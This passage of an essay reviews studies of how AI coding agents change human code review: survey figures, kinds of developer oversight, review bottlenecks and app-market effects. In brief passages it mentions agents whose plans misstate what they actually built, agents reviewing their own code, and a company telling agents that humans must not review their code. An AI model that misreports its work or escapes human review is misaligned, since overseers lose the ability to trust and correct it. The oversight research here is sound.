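The third row, however, suggests that some of this judgement has only moved to a later stage. Interviewees said that authors discuss design less beforehand because AI lets them build a design quickly and try it. One manager's team now reviews the design and the code together. An agent might rebuild the button in an hour, so a late objection to its design wastes less work than when a person spent three days on it. But the reviewer now has to work through a whole implementation to find a mistake that one paragraph of a plan might have revealed.

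The decision to build something at all may have moved to code review in the same way. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, quotes Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit. Gill says that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive, and that "review is the only gate left". Gill sells review tools, so he has a reason to stress their importance. If he is right, though, reviewers now have to judge whether a project is worth building, a decision that product managers, who knew more about the customers and the budget, used to make.

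### How AI enables, forces and complicates the change

Newman and colleagues think AI enables a change in the reviewer's role by dealing with many small problems before a person looks at the code. In the survey, 82% of developers had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Interviewees who could trust an AI reviewer to find most defects felt more comfortable concentrating on design.

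That trust may be misplaced. Of the developers asked, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried as often that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

AI also forces the change by giving reviewers more to read. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said overly large pull requests had become more common, and 13% said they had become less common. The most common reaction was to be more selective about what to look at within each pull request, which 57% of developers said they did more than before. These developers may focus on "higher-level concerns" partly because they don't have time to read the code.

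Third, AI makes the higher-level questions harder to answer. A reviewer who wonders why the button stores books separately would normally ask the author. But 49% of developers said that authors who can't explain or justify a change had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common. One interviewee's colleagues answer such questions with "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another used to review less strictly when a colleague had a good record, but now treats every pull request as if an intern had written it. Reviewers can therefore rely less on a colleague's reputation when judging code.

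Some errors are also visible only to someone who knows the wider system. In one case, an AI-written change fixed a problem in an email program but would have caused another in the way everyone normally views mail. The team noticed the second problem only after merging the change. A reviewer who checked only whether the change solved the stated problem would have missed it.

Developers were more likely to say that descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer (47%) than more common (20%), but several interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions leave out why the author made the change. These interviewees reviewed more code than most of the survey's respondents, and some worked with old code that AI handles badly, so both groups may be describing their own work accurately.

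When developers picked the two most helpful remedies they had used or seen, they most often chose having authors review their own changes first (27%) and giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). Self-review returns some of the checking to the author. Added context makes the change more self-contained, which also seems to be what makes single steps easier to judge.

### Before, during and after the agent's work

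The developer who uses an agent has usually made some decisions before the pull request exists, so a reviewer sees only part of the oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who used agents at least weekly. The levels in the last column roughly match the task hierarchy.

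| Kind of oversight | What developers do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Forbid certain deletions, rule out some code libraries, write standing instructions | All steps at once |
| Planning together | Agree on a design with the agent and split the task into small parts | Feature or project |
| Watching | Follow the agent's log and stop it if it goes wrong | Step |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask another AI to judge them | Feature |

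The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and twelve of the developers worked at one company, so habits may have changed since then or may differ elsewhere. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after a task, which partly explains why the answers fall into these groups.

Developers differed widely in how much they limited their agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. A limit lets a developer judge a kind of step once, so nobody has to spot the dangerous command among a hundred harmless ones. It works only for dangers the developer anticipated, and several developers felt they had little control over what the agent did.

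Planning with the agent takes more effort. Developers asked the agent for a plan, questioned it and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. One had learned "do not completely go hands-off" after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another. A reviewer who saw each part separately might have approved them all. Developers hoped that agreeing on the design early would leave less to review and repair.

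Hardly any of the developers watched the agent work. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which agents finish quickly. Watching also didn't help much when something went wrong. One developer found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

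Developers discussed reviewing work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. They reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations whose design didn't matter.

Developers also found that each correction created more reviewing, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, and they felt they had to check all the code again. If reviewing the bookshop's button takes an hour and the agent needs three attempts, the owner could spend three hours reviewing. That is still less than the three days a person needed to build the button, but it may be more than the agent's total working time.

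To save time, many developers treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. They also treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Suppose the agent plans to reuse the shop's wish list for the button, but runs into difficulties and builds a second list. An owner who approves the work because the plan was good has checked a design that the agent didn't follow.

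These shortcuts let a developer accept a feature without understanding its code. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider them imperfect but necessary ways to do a good enough review. Whether they are good enough depends on how often they miss errors, which interviews can't measure.

### Slower reviews, more reviewing and no more bug reports

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied how AI tools affect code review at hundreds of companies, using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineers' work. Companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopters with changes over the same period at companies that hadn't yet adopted them. If approval times rose by seven hours at adopters and one hour at the other companies, they would attribute six hours to AI. This assumes that, without AI, approval times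 would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, without a clear rise in finished work. The effects are larger in the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies. Woodruff (2026) summarises them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Measure | Change after a company adopts agents |
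|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent reviewing | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Under the labour estimates, someone who used to code for 20 hours a week and review for five would now code for about 15.5 hours and review for about 7. The typical developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reported reviewing for 6–10 hours a week, compared with an average of 3.2 at Google a decade ago, though the companies differ in other ways.

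Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the flood of code by approving it without much thought. After reading the paper, he withdrew this and concluded that review had become slower and more rigorous. Review is clearly slower, but it is less certain that it is more rigorous. The labour spent on reviewing grew by 43% and the number of lines by 44%, so reviewers may be spending about as long on each line as before. The longer active reviews could include time waiting for authors to make corrections. Still, the figures don't suggest that the typical company has given up on reading code.

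The steady number of bug reports is reassuring, since the companies were producing much more code. Woodruff notes that the number of reports doesn't measure how many failures were serious, and that companies that pay to analyse their engineers' work may be more disciplined than most. Some faults also take longer to appear than these companies have been using agents. Bug reports can't show whether a feature was worth building, a question many reviewers say they now spend more time on.

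Companies can't easily solve the problem by hiring more reviewers. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, compared with 17.2% if companies had assigned reviewers at random. Newcomers need time to learn the code, and may learn it more slowly if agents write most of it. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will grow by about 58% by 2031 if reviewing doesn't speed up, and by about 341% if it speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that this gap will tempt managers to make reviewing look faster, for instance by approving more changes automatically.

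Other evidence suggests that developers are reviewing code less carefully, though not necessarily because of agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in how people develop software. Some of those changes may involve AI, since contributors to projects without agents can still use AI to write or review code.

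### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the effects of AI further, from lines of code to apps that people use. Demirer also worked on the chaining model of AI steps. The three researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with people who appeared not to use AI at the time would have been less reliable, because some of those people were probably using it privately.

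The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

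So commits rose by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. A project here is a separate body of code the developer contributed to, which may be larger or smaller than the bookshop's redesign. A release is a version packaged for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as reviewing. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. If AI produces x times as much code, human effort stays the same and both count equally (a simplification), finished output is multiplied by

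(0.5 · x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3).

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Beyond some point, nearly all the extra code waits for someone to deal with it.

A human bottleneck would produce shrinking gains like these, but so could other things. Agents may write longer code for the same feature or save their work more often, which would inflate the first few rows. Developers may use AI for experiments they never intend to release, put more improvements into each release, or run out of ideas worth releasing. The estimate of 0.25 doesn't rule these out, because Demirer and colleagues calculated it from the shrinking gains by assuming their model is right. Chen and Stratton's evidence for a bottleneck is more direct, since they observed slower approvals and more labour going into reviews.

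Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

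Perhaps many of these apps weren't worth building. If so, AI has made it easier to produce features and apps without making people better at choosing which ones to produce. But good apps may take time to find users, and people have only so many hours a day for apps. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether low quality or slow discovery explains the result. They also had no data on software that companies use internally, which may be useful without ever appearing in a marketplace.

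### Companies that remove the human reviewer

Some companies have responded to the bottleneck by having AI review the work. Newman and colleagues cite *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which describes a mid-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The reviewing load grew just as much, and AI largely replaced human reviewers. Kerner reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. Like the tests an agent writes for its own code, its reviews of that code aren't independent evidence.

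A few companies go further. According to Newman and colleagues, OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. People there can exercise judgement only before the agents start, when deciding what to build, or after they finish, when trying the result. By contrast, the Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, requires a person to review every pull request.

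Checking is now one of the main things slowing down even the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code. She said that writing code and tests rarely holds her team up any more, and that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks.

### Did reviewers move up, or were they pushed?

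One explanation for the change is that people have moved to higher-level questions because their judgment is best there. AI finds the misspelt names and forgotten special cases, and people contribute their knowledge of the product and its users. The interviewees who trusted AI reviewers described something like this, and many reviewers say AI has improved their work.

But people don't seem to be especially good at the higher-level questions. At companies that test their features, most ideas that experienced staff approve don't improve what they were meant to improve. A reviewer who decides in ten minutes that the bookshop needs a "save for later" button is unlikely to do better.

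It can make sense for people to spend time on a question they answer badly if AI answers it even worse. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 60 out of 100 coding mistakes, and a person who reads the code would find 20 of the remaining 40. If the person instead checked the purpose of each change, they would recognise 30 out of 100 changes that address the wrong problem, and the AI would recognise none. If both kinds of problem are equally common and harmful, checking the purpose is more useful, even though the person misses 70% of those problems and only 50% of the coding mistakes the AI leaves. If the AI found only 30 of the coding mistakes, reading the code would be more useful, because the person would find 35 more. Few teams know their AI reviewer's miss rate well enough to tell which case they are in.

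The other explanation is that the volume of code has pushed people to oversee work at a higher level. Newman and colleagues found that developers who had used AI for reviewing had slightly more trouble with the volume than those who hadn't, probably because the volume had led them to use it. If AI had mainly freed reviewers from tedious work, those who used it should have found it easier to keep up. In addition, 47% of developers said they failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted more often than before, while 19% said this happened less often. People who had moved to a higher level because it was a better use of their time would have less reason to feel this way.

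The decline in early design discussions also fits this explanation better, because a reviewer who wanted to concentrate on design would usually prefer to settle it before the agent produces thousands of lines of code. But authors decide when to ask for advice, and some have a good reason to build a quick version first, so the decline is only weak evidence about what reviewers want.

Volume probably explains most of the timing, while AI reviewers make the change easier to accept. To separate the two effects, a company could give randomly chosen reviewers half as many pull requests for a month, without changing their AI tools, and see what they comment on. If they went back to reading the code closely, lack of time had been keeping them from it. The company could also plant a few coding mistakes and a few changes that solve the wrong problem, and measure how often reviewers miss each kind.
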